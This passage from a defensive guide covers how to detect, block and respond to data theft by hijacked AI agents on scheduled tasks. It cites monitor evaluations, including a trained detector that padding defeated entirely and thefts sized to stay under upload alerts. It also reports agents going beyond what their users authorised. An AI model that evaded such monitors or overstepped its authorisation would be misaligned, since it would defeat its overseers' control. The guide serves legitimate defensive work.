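Many companies alert on large uploads. Suppose the limit is 50 MB a day and a hijacked task sends 5 MB a night for 14 nights:

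14 × 5 MB = 70 MB.

The thief takes more than the limit in total, but never more than a tenth of it in a single day, so the alert never goes off, however long the theft continues. MITRE notes that exfiltration may include limits on the size of each transmission, so an attacker may well do this deliberately.

Applying the same 50 MB limit to a 14-day total would catch the theft on the eleventh night, when the total reaches 55 MB, but it would also flag any legitimate task that sends 4 MB a night. Keeping a separate total for each task and destination works better. The nightly summary task normally sends about 3,000 characters, or roughly 3 kB, so a 5 MB upload stands out on the first night at more than 1,600 times the usual amount.

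Rules that flag large outbound transfers will miss a stolen password or the short download links that the Copilot Cowork attack sent, because both involve little data. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration to Cloud Storage* (2025) looks for reads in sensitive folders followed by high outbound traffic, and neither case would meet the second condition.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a company has 2,000 scheduled runs a day and an attacker has compromised one of them. A rule catches 90 per cent of compromised runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It will flag about 20 of the 1,999 clean runs, and on average 0.9 of the compromised one. The chance that any given alert is real is

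0.9 / (0.9 + 19.99) ≈ 4 per cent.

Although the rule is quite accurate, 24 of every 25 alerts are false because clean runs far outnumber runs with theft. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000.

The defender can require a second signal before raising an alert. Suppose the second signal catches 80 per cent of compromised runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If the two signals are independent, their rates multiply, so together they catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of compromised runs and wrongly flag 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 per cent of clean ones.

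| Rule | Compromised runs caught | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 90% | 20 | 4% |
| Both signals, independent | 72% | 1 | 42% |
| Both signals, with related errors | 72% | 6 | 11% |
| Either signal | 98% | 119 | 0.8% |

The third row assumes that the second signal wrongly flags 30 per cent of the runs that the first one wrongly flagged. This is closer to what a defender should expect, because a new client brings both a new folder and a new channel, so a rule that requires both signals will still flag legitimate runs. A canary combines well with a first-seen destination because a new client gives no one a reason to open the decoy file.

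The drop in detection from 90 to 72 per cent may matter less for a theft that repeats each night. If the chance of detection were independent each night, the 72 per cent rate would rise to 92 per cent over two nights, but runs of the same task are not independent. Even when a repeated theft is caught, the files taken on the first night have already been stolen.

### What researchers have measured

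The 1 per cent false-alarm rate in that example is lower than published monitors usually achieve. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples. None of the eleven varied that share, so none tested how detectors perform when attacks are rare.

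They then tested several detectors on two sets of agent records. One set, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic runs in five areas, including email and banking. The other comes from recorded runs of AgentDojo, the benchmark that CaMeL's designers also used. Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on two other benchmarks, RAS-Eval and ATBench. The last column of the table below applies each false-alarm rate to the company with 2,000 runs.

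| Monitor | Test data | Attacks caught | Clean runs flagged | False alerts a day in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 76 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 346 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 626 |
| Small neural network that reads the sequence of tools | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 90 |
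| Zavrak's decision trees (XGBoost) | RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 142 |
| Zavrak's decision trees (random forest) | ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | 422 |

No security team could review even the shortest of these lists every day. AgentDrift deliberately includes difficult clean runs, which partly explains its high false-alarm rates, and a company's routine summaries may be easier to judge. Still, the same monitor with the same model had a false-alarm rate of 3.8 per cent on one set and 31.3 per cent on the other, so a published rate is a poor guide to how a monitor will do on a company's own tasks.

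Two detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift performed almost perfectly on it, with false-alarm rates of 0.1 per cent or less. On AgentDojo they did no better than chance. One of them had learned quirks of how the data was generated, such as how often "2026" appeared in each type of run. Trained detectors were also easy to fool. When the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to the injected text, the neural network's detection rate fell from 68.2 per cent to zero, because it had learned to associate short tool results with attacks. The researchers did not check whether the padded injections would still hijack an agent.

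Zavrak's results show that detection is much less accurate when records contain only metadata. The study measures detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. A neural network scored 0.64 with tool names, response lengths and a numeric code for each call's inputs, and 0.917 with the text of the calls and responses. A company that gets only metadata from its cloud tasks should therefore not expect much from a detector trained on it.

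Content helped detect some attacks more than others. When the attacker changed only a tool's input, such as a file path, the network caught 36.8 per cent of the attacks in one test. Sending a hijacked summary to a different Slack channel is this type of change, and a simple list of permitted channels would catch it every time.

### Telling the monitor what the task is for

A monitor does better if it knows the task's purpose. Copty, Haiby and colleagues tested this at Microsoft on more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs (*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, 2026). They condensed company policy, the agent's role and its configuration into a profile of permitted work, tools and data. A monitor that read the profile after each run scored an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.897 when given the raw configuration and 0.843 with no context. AlignmentCheck scored 0.909. The improvement from the profile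 is large, although AUROC doesn't measure how many false alerts a company would get.

An explicit statement of what the user authorised also helps monitors that check actions before they run. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) replayed recorded actions to the permission checkers of three coding agents, with and without such a statement.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | With a scope statement | Authorised actions blocked | With a scope statement |
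|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code result rests on only 24 out-of-scope actions, so its exact percentages are uncertain. But misses and false blocks fell together in all three products, whereas a stricter checker normally misses fewer out-of-scope actions but blocks more authorised ones. Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not achieve the same improvement. It refused all 197 second-stage requests it received, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

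Scheduled tasks suit this method because the owner can write down each task's purpose in advance. The owner should store that statement of purpose separately from the saved instruction, because an attacker who can edit the instruction could otherwise authorise the theft.

### Alerts in the morning or rules that stop a run

In the invented run with the stolen password, the message went to the client's channel 13 seconds after the agent read the settings file. The telemetry may take up to five seconds to leave the machine, so the collector may have only eight seconds to apply a rule and block the message. Few monitoring systems are that quick. A rule that works from the logs can alert somebody to the theft, but a rule meant to prevent it has to check the action before it happens, in the agent's software, the proxy or the posting script.

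Having a language model check every event in advance would be slow and expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a design in which fixed rules select the pending actions that deserve attention, and a language model checks only those and can block them.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the user's approvals, works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, harmless actions such as reading files run unchecked. A fast filter screens the rest, and a slower check that reasons in writing reviews whatever the filter flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so instructions injected through an email cannot reach it directly.

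| Stage | Real tool calls wrongly blocked (10,000) | Synthetic thefts missed (1,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 5.7% | 17% |

In the overeager actions, Claude went beyond what its user had authorised, with no attacker involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

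The 0.4 per cent rate of false blocks applies to each call. If a run makes 20 calls that need checking and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^20, or about 7.7 per cent. That would affect about 154 of the 2,000 runs each day, too many to handle as alerts. The blocks themselves are tolerable, because the agent is told that the action was refused and usually finds another way to do the job. Claude Code ends an unattended command-line run after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, and a run that ends this way is worth an alert.

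Later tests of the classifier were favourable, though Anthropic commissioned or ran them on its own product. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts. They refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. After 50 or more prompts, the testers caught about 5 per cent. An owner who gives up live approval for a scheduled task may therefore lose less protection than it seems, if a good classifier takes over.

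Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic failures and thefts. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Another outside test found no successful prompt injection in 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, since the attacks had succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without it.

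Anthropic has also made sending code or secrets outside the company a "hard deny", which the classifier should block even if the user asks for it. This matters when an attacker has altered the saved instruction. The classifier still has to recognise the action as theft, and it may not do so when the data goes out as a message in a familiar Slack workspace.

False alarms affect security teams and task owners differently. With the single rule from the earlier example, the security team would have 20 false alerts to investigate every day. If the rule stopped the runs instead, each weekday task would fail about once in 100 runs, or every five months. If stopping a run required both signals, and their errors were independent, each task would fail once in 2,000 runs, or about once in nearly eight years. Owners can tolerate that more easily than a small team can handle 20 alerts a day, although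 some tasks, such as payroll, should never fail silently.

| Signal | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| A canary's string in an outgoing message | Stop the run and alert someone at once |
| A destination that is not on the task's list | Block the message |
| An agent creating or changing a schedule during an unattended run | Block the change and send an alert |
| A file read outside the task's folder | Block the read where the software can enforce the limit, and otherwise hold any message from that run |
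| A job with notifications turned off that contacts an outside address | Alert |
| A departure from the task's past runs, or a monitor's suspicion | Hold the message until someone has read it |

When it is unclear whether a message contains stolen data, it can be held for review. The nightly summary's posting script could keep a suspicious summary on the disk and notify the manager. A false alarm would delay the team's update by an hour, whereas posting a summary from a hijacked run would expose the password at one in the morning to a thief who can read the channel.

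## Testing the controls and responding to an alert

A defender can check that an outbound rule is working by attempting a forbidden transfer with fake data. Without this test, an absence of alerts could mean either that nothing has tried to break the rule or that somebody has switched it off by mistake. The test also shows whether the alert reaches a person and how quickly that person acts on it.

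### A safe test

The tester sets up a separate account with the same proxy and permission settings as the real task, but with no real mail, files or connectors. The account's folder holds fake documents, each containing a unique string, as a canary file does. The tester changes the strings for every trial so that they can match any string that arrives late to the run that sent it.

The test data should go to a server or a spare Slack workspace that the company owns, so that a routine test doesn't tell an attacker who is investigating. Ben Moha's decoy for RememberAll could have done so, because it contained the researcher's own name and went to a topic that the thief could read.

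A scheduled job then tries to post a short text to an approved test channel, which should succeed, and to upload a fake file to the company's unlisted server, which should fail. If the post also fails, the network may be down, so the failed upload doesn't show that the controls work. Before the test, the tester should upload a file from an unrestricted computer to confirm that the server accepts uploads.

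A short script run under the agent's user account is better for this test than the agent itself, because a model may decline to send the file, leaving the proxy with no request to block. The script always tries to send it, as a fully hijacked agent might. A second test with the real agent then covers what the script bypasses, such as blocked connector tools and telemetry. If the model refuses to send the file, the tester should record "not attempted" rather than "blocked".

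For each forbidden transfer, the tester records whether the control blocked it, whether an alert appeared, how long the alert took and how much data arrived. These results are invented:

| Forbidden attempt | Blocked? | Time to alert | Data received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a 40 kB file to an unlisted server | Yes | 20 seconds | None |
| Upload the file to a permitted service, using another account | Yes | No alert | None |
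| Post 2 kB to a webhook in a spare workspace | No | No alert | 2 kB |
| Post 20 messages of 1 kB to an unlisted channel | After the sixth | 45 seconds | 6 kB |

The second attempt failed, but nobody would have noticed it, so a real attacker could have kept trying other routes. In the fourth attempt, a log-based rule reacted too late to protect a password in the first message. The last column should come from the destination's own log, because a control may report a block after some data has already left.

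The timing should begin when the run actually starts, because Anthropic delays each local task by a few minutes after its set time. The delay is always the same for a given task.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends coordinating such tests with the security team so that nobody mistakes them for an attack (*Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks*, 2021). Telling one member of the team is enough. If everyone knows when a test will happen, it won't measure how quickly they would notice a real alert.

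### What a pass proves

A pass shows that a control stopped one kind of transfer, from one machine, with that day's settings. It gives little evidence of whether the model would resist an injection, and none about a cloud task, whose traffic takes a different route. The tester should repeat the test after any change to the settings or the product.

Tests that involve a model need more than one trial. Agents can act differently on identical prompts, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in other countries. The causes include randomness in the model and changes in what else it has read.

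As with repeated injections, the probability that a control holds in all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the control's failure rate. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
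| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Thirty clean trials do not rule out a control that fails about 10 per cent of the time, because such a control would pass all 30 about once in 20 tries. It would also have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next 30 attempts, which for a nightly task is the following month.

At one run every half hour, 30 trials take about 15 hours instead of a month. The form for local Claude tasks allows at most one run an hour, but a user can ask Claude to set a shorter interval.

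Thirty identical trials of a proxy rule provide much less evidence than the formula implies, because the rule will treat the same request the same way every time. Varying the conditions is more useful, for example by testing after a restart, on a home network, or during the catch-up run after the computer has slept overnight. Repetition is more informative for parts that vary on their own, such as the model, a classifier or alert delivery. The wording of those tests should vary too, because the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning.

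One failure in 30 trials raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 15 per cent. Finding the cause of the failure matters more than the new percentage, and the trial count restarts from zero after a repair.

### Step 1: Stop the run and pause the schedule

Official guidance gives the general order of a response but few details about agents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, leaves out detailed instructions because the techniques change too often. In May 2026, Nelson was still asking which incidents should prompt new guidance on AI (*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A defender therefore has to adapt the general steps to each product.

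The responder should pause a Claude task before deleting anything and, if a run is still in progress, open its session and stop it. Closing the desktop app is less reliable because the app looks for missed runs when it next opens, so an investigator who opened it to examine the task could restart the theft. Disconnecting the laptop from the network stops a local task but not a cloud one.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* starts with stopping the gateway, the agent's main process. The operator then limits the gateway to connections from the machine it runs on, disables risky direct messages and removes any entry that lets everyone give the agent instructions.

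CISA advises telling users about a compromised system by phone rather than email. This matters more with a hijacked agent, which may be able to read the owner's mailbox and Slack channels, including messages about the investigation.

Some organisations let an attacker continue in an isolated system to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department first and warn that delay in stopping the attacker can be dangerous. When the theft is scheduled, waiting for another run would risk another night's files, and the records of earlier runs may already show how the theft works.

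### Step 2: Preserve the records

Before anyone repairs anything, the responder copies the task's saved instruction, settings, approvals and run history, along with the transcripts, telemetry and proxy logs. The responder also copies the suspicious email, skill or instruction file.

After an alert, the first records to copy are those that expire soonest, such as OpenClaw's job transcripts, which are kept for 24 hours. OpenClaw also writes its main log to a temporary folder, which some systems empty when they restart. Copying these records before changing passwords is safer, because some password changes require a restart. OpenClaw's own guide instead puts collecting evidence last, after changing passwords and reviewing the logs.

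If a computer needs forensic examination, CISA recommends capturing its memory as well as its disk, so nobody should switch it off beforehand. CISA also recommends keeping a detailed log of all the evidence. The evidence may contain the stolen passwords, and Nelson and colleagues advise letting only authorised staff access it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it. If a company sets up this approval step before an incident, it would stop a hijacked agent from deleting the evidence through the normal tools.

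### Step 3: Revoke sessions and connector access

The responder signs the task's owner out of the agent product, disconnects the task's connectors, and removes the agent's access in each connected service. According to Slack, an administrator on its Enterprise plans can use an audit log entry about suspicious activity to sign a member out, or can configure an automatic response. Either step may leave a connector's own access in place, so the administrator should also remove the app.

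A webhook needs no sign-in, so the responder has to delete each exposed one separately. The responder should also remove the task's "always allow" approvals, because they will otherwise apply as soon as somebody resumes the task.

### Step 4: Replace exposed credentials

The responder should cut off the agent's access before changing any passwords, because the agent could read the new ones from the same settings file as the old ones. The responder should then work from a different computer, first replacing the credentials that the run opened and then any others it could have reached. CISA recommends changing keys and account secrets wherever an organization suspects a compromise, without waiting for proof that a thief used them.

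In OpenClaw, a new gateway password takes effect immediately only if the login method stays the same. The responder should therefore try the old password and confirm that it fails.

### Step 5: Establish what left

The investigator combines the records into one timeline, starting from the first run after the attacker's change, which may have happened days before the alert. If the records contain only metadata, a cautious investigator assumes that everything the run read has left the machine, including any text it loaded from earlier sessions.

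The search also has to go beyond the task that raised the alert. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's size one of the hardest parts of a response, and warn that a superficial search can let the attack continue on other targets. If an email carried the injection, the company should search every mailbox for the same message, and if a skill carried it, every computer for the same skill.

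The result determines whom the company must tell. According to Nelson and colleagues, the notification rules depend on the organisation's sector, its location and where its customers are, and new rules appear often. The legal department should therefore join the response before the investigation ends.

### Step 6: Find what would restart the theft

CISA advises accounting for every way an attacker could return before removing any of them, because attackers often have several. The following places need checking:

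| Place | What to look for | Why it can survive a partial clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Other schedules | New or edited jobs in the agent product, the agent's own scheduler and the operating system | A job can outlast the skill that created it |
| Folders of deleted Claude tasks | A saved instruction that nobody recognises | Deleting a local task leaves its folder on the disk |
| Skills and plugins | Anything the owner did not install, or from the same publisher | One skill can install another |
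| Instruction files | Added lines in SOUL.md, AGENTS.md or HEARTBEAT.md | The lines can remain after the skill has gone |
| Memory | Preferences that the owner does not remember expressing | The agent can load them in later runs |
| Chat integrations | New bots and new names on the list of permitted senders | The attacker can give instructions without a schedule |
| Webhooks | New addresses, and changed delivery addresses in a job's settings | They work without a login |
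| Agent settings | Added tool servers, wider permissions and access from other machines | Removing a job does not reverse them |
| The computer | Unfamiliar programs, especially ones that allow remote control | They do not need the agent at all |

The folder left behind by a deleted Claude task cannot start a run by itself, because it does not contain the schedule. The folder and the task's past sessions, which Claude archives instead of deleting, are useful evidence. The responder should copy the folder, then delete it by hand so that nobody reuses the instruction in it.

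OpenClaw has changed its name, and older installations may keep data in a folder with an earlier name. Securonix's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* lists three folders that may hold its memory, keys and conversation histories, which were stored in plain text at the time of the report. Searching only the current folder could miss an old key that still works.

If a job keeps restoring the attacker's text, as in Zenity's demonstration, the responder has to remove the job before repairing the file. Zenity also used the agent to install a conventional remote-control program on the computer. If a hijacked agent could run commands, rebuilding the machine from a trusted copy is safer than cleaning individual files. Any backup used to restore the agent's memory should date from before the first bad run.

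CISA recommends watching for the attacker's return after the clean-up. For scheduled tasks, this monitoring should last at least one full cycle of the longest schedule, because a weekly job may do nothing for six days. The responder should also repeat the control test before the owner resumes the task.

### Removing data from a chat channel

If the hijacked run posted a password in the channel that the project manager's company shares with a client, the responder should copy the message, with its time and channel identifier, and then delete the original without waiting for the rest of the investigation.

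Workspace owners and administrators can delete anyone's messages in public channels and in private channels they have joined, according to Slack's *Data Management*. Deletion is permanent, and Slack has no built-in way to delete messages in bulk. If the agent posted 50 messages, deleting the channel would be quicker, but that also permanently deletes the messages' revision history, whatever the company's retention settings. Enterprise customers can instead use approved outside apps to act on messages in bulk.

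A deleted message may still exist elsewhere:

- Slack can keep a record of edits and deletions if the workspace's settings require it. Under some settings, Slack also keeps manually deleted files available to the company through exports.
- A separate legal archive keeps its own copy, which deletion in Slack does not affect, according to Salesforce's *Manage Data Retention*.
- An installed app may have received the message on its own server. Slack's *Events API* sends apps the events they have subscribed to, as their permissions allow.
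- The client's company may have an archive or apps of its own.

On Enterprise plans, Slack's audit log records downloads of uploaded files. But when a legal-archive app downloads a file, the log lists the person who installed the app as the downloader, according to Slack's *Audit Logs API*, so a download that appears to be an employee's may have been automatic. The log does not include the contents of messages or files, according to Salesforce's *Use Discovery and Audit Logs APIs*.

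An audit log that shows no downloads does not rule out copying, because someone in the channel could have written down the password or photographed the screen. Deleting the message limits who can read it afterwards, but the company still has to replace the password and treat any confidential text as disclosed.

### A theft at 3 a.m.

Suppose a malicious skill has added a daily job to the manager's computer. At 3 a.m., on its first run, the job reads a project budget and a settings file with a password, then tries to upload both to an outside server. Nobody looks at the computer or the alerts until 9 a.m. The times below are invented:

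| Time | Without automatic blocking | With automatic blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | The job reads both files | The job reads both files |
| 03:01 | Both files reach the thief | The proxy refuses the upload, and the software ends the run, pauses the job and sends an alert |
| 03:01 to 09:00 | The thief can use the password | The job stays paused |
| 09:00 | The manager notices the job and pauses it | The security team reads the alert and checks the pause |
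| 09:10 | The team starts copying the records | The team starts copying the records |
| 09:25 | It revokes sessions and connectors | It revokes sessions and connectors |
| 09:40 | It replaces the password | It replaces the password as a precaution |
| 10:00 | It looks for uses of the password since 03:01 and assesses the loss of the budget | It checks that no data left by another route |
| 11:00 | It searches for surviving access | It searches for surviving access |
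| 03:00 the next day | It watches for another run | It watches for another run |

Without blocking, the thief has a working password for 6 hours and 39 minutes, and an hourly job would finish six runs before anyone arrived. Blocking leaves the team with nearly the same work but no known theft to deal with. The team still replaces the password because the agent read it and copies may remain in the transcripts or logs.

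The pause in the right-hand column requires a rule written in advance. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the upload were blocked but the job kept running, the agent could try another route.

A company without automatic blocking could instead wake someone when the alert arrives. If that person started at 03:02 and took the same 40 minutes to replace the password, the thief could use the stolen one for only 41 minutes. But the thief would already have the budget, taken at 03:01, and the company cannot replace a budget as it can a password. An on-call rota therefore reduces the harm from stolen credentials much more than the harm from stolen documents, because only blocking the transfer can protect documents.
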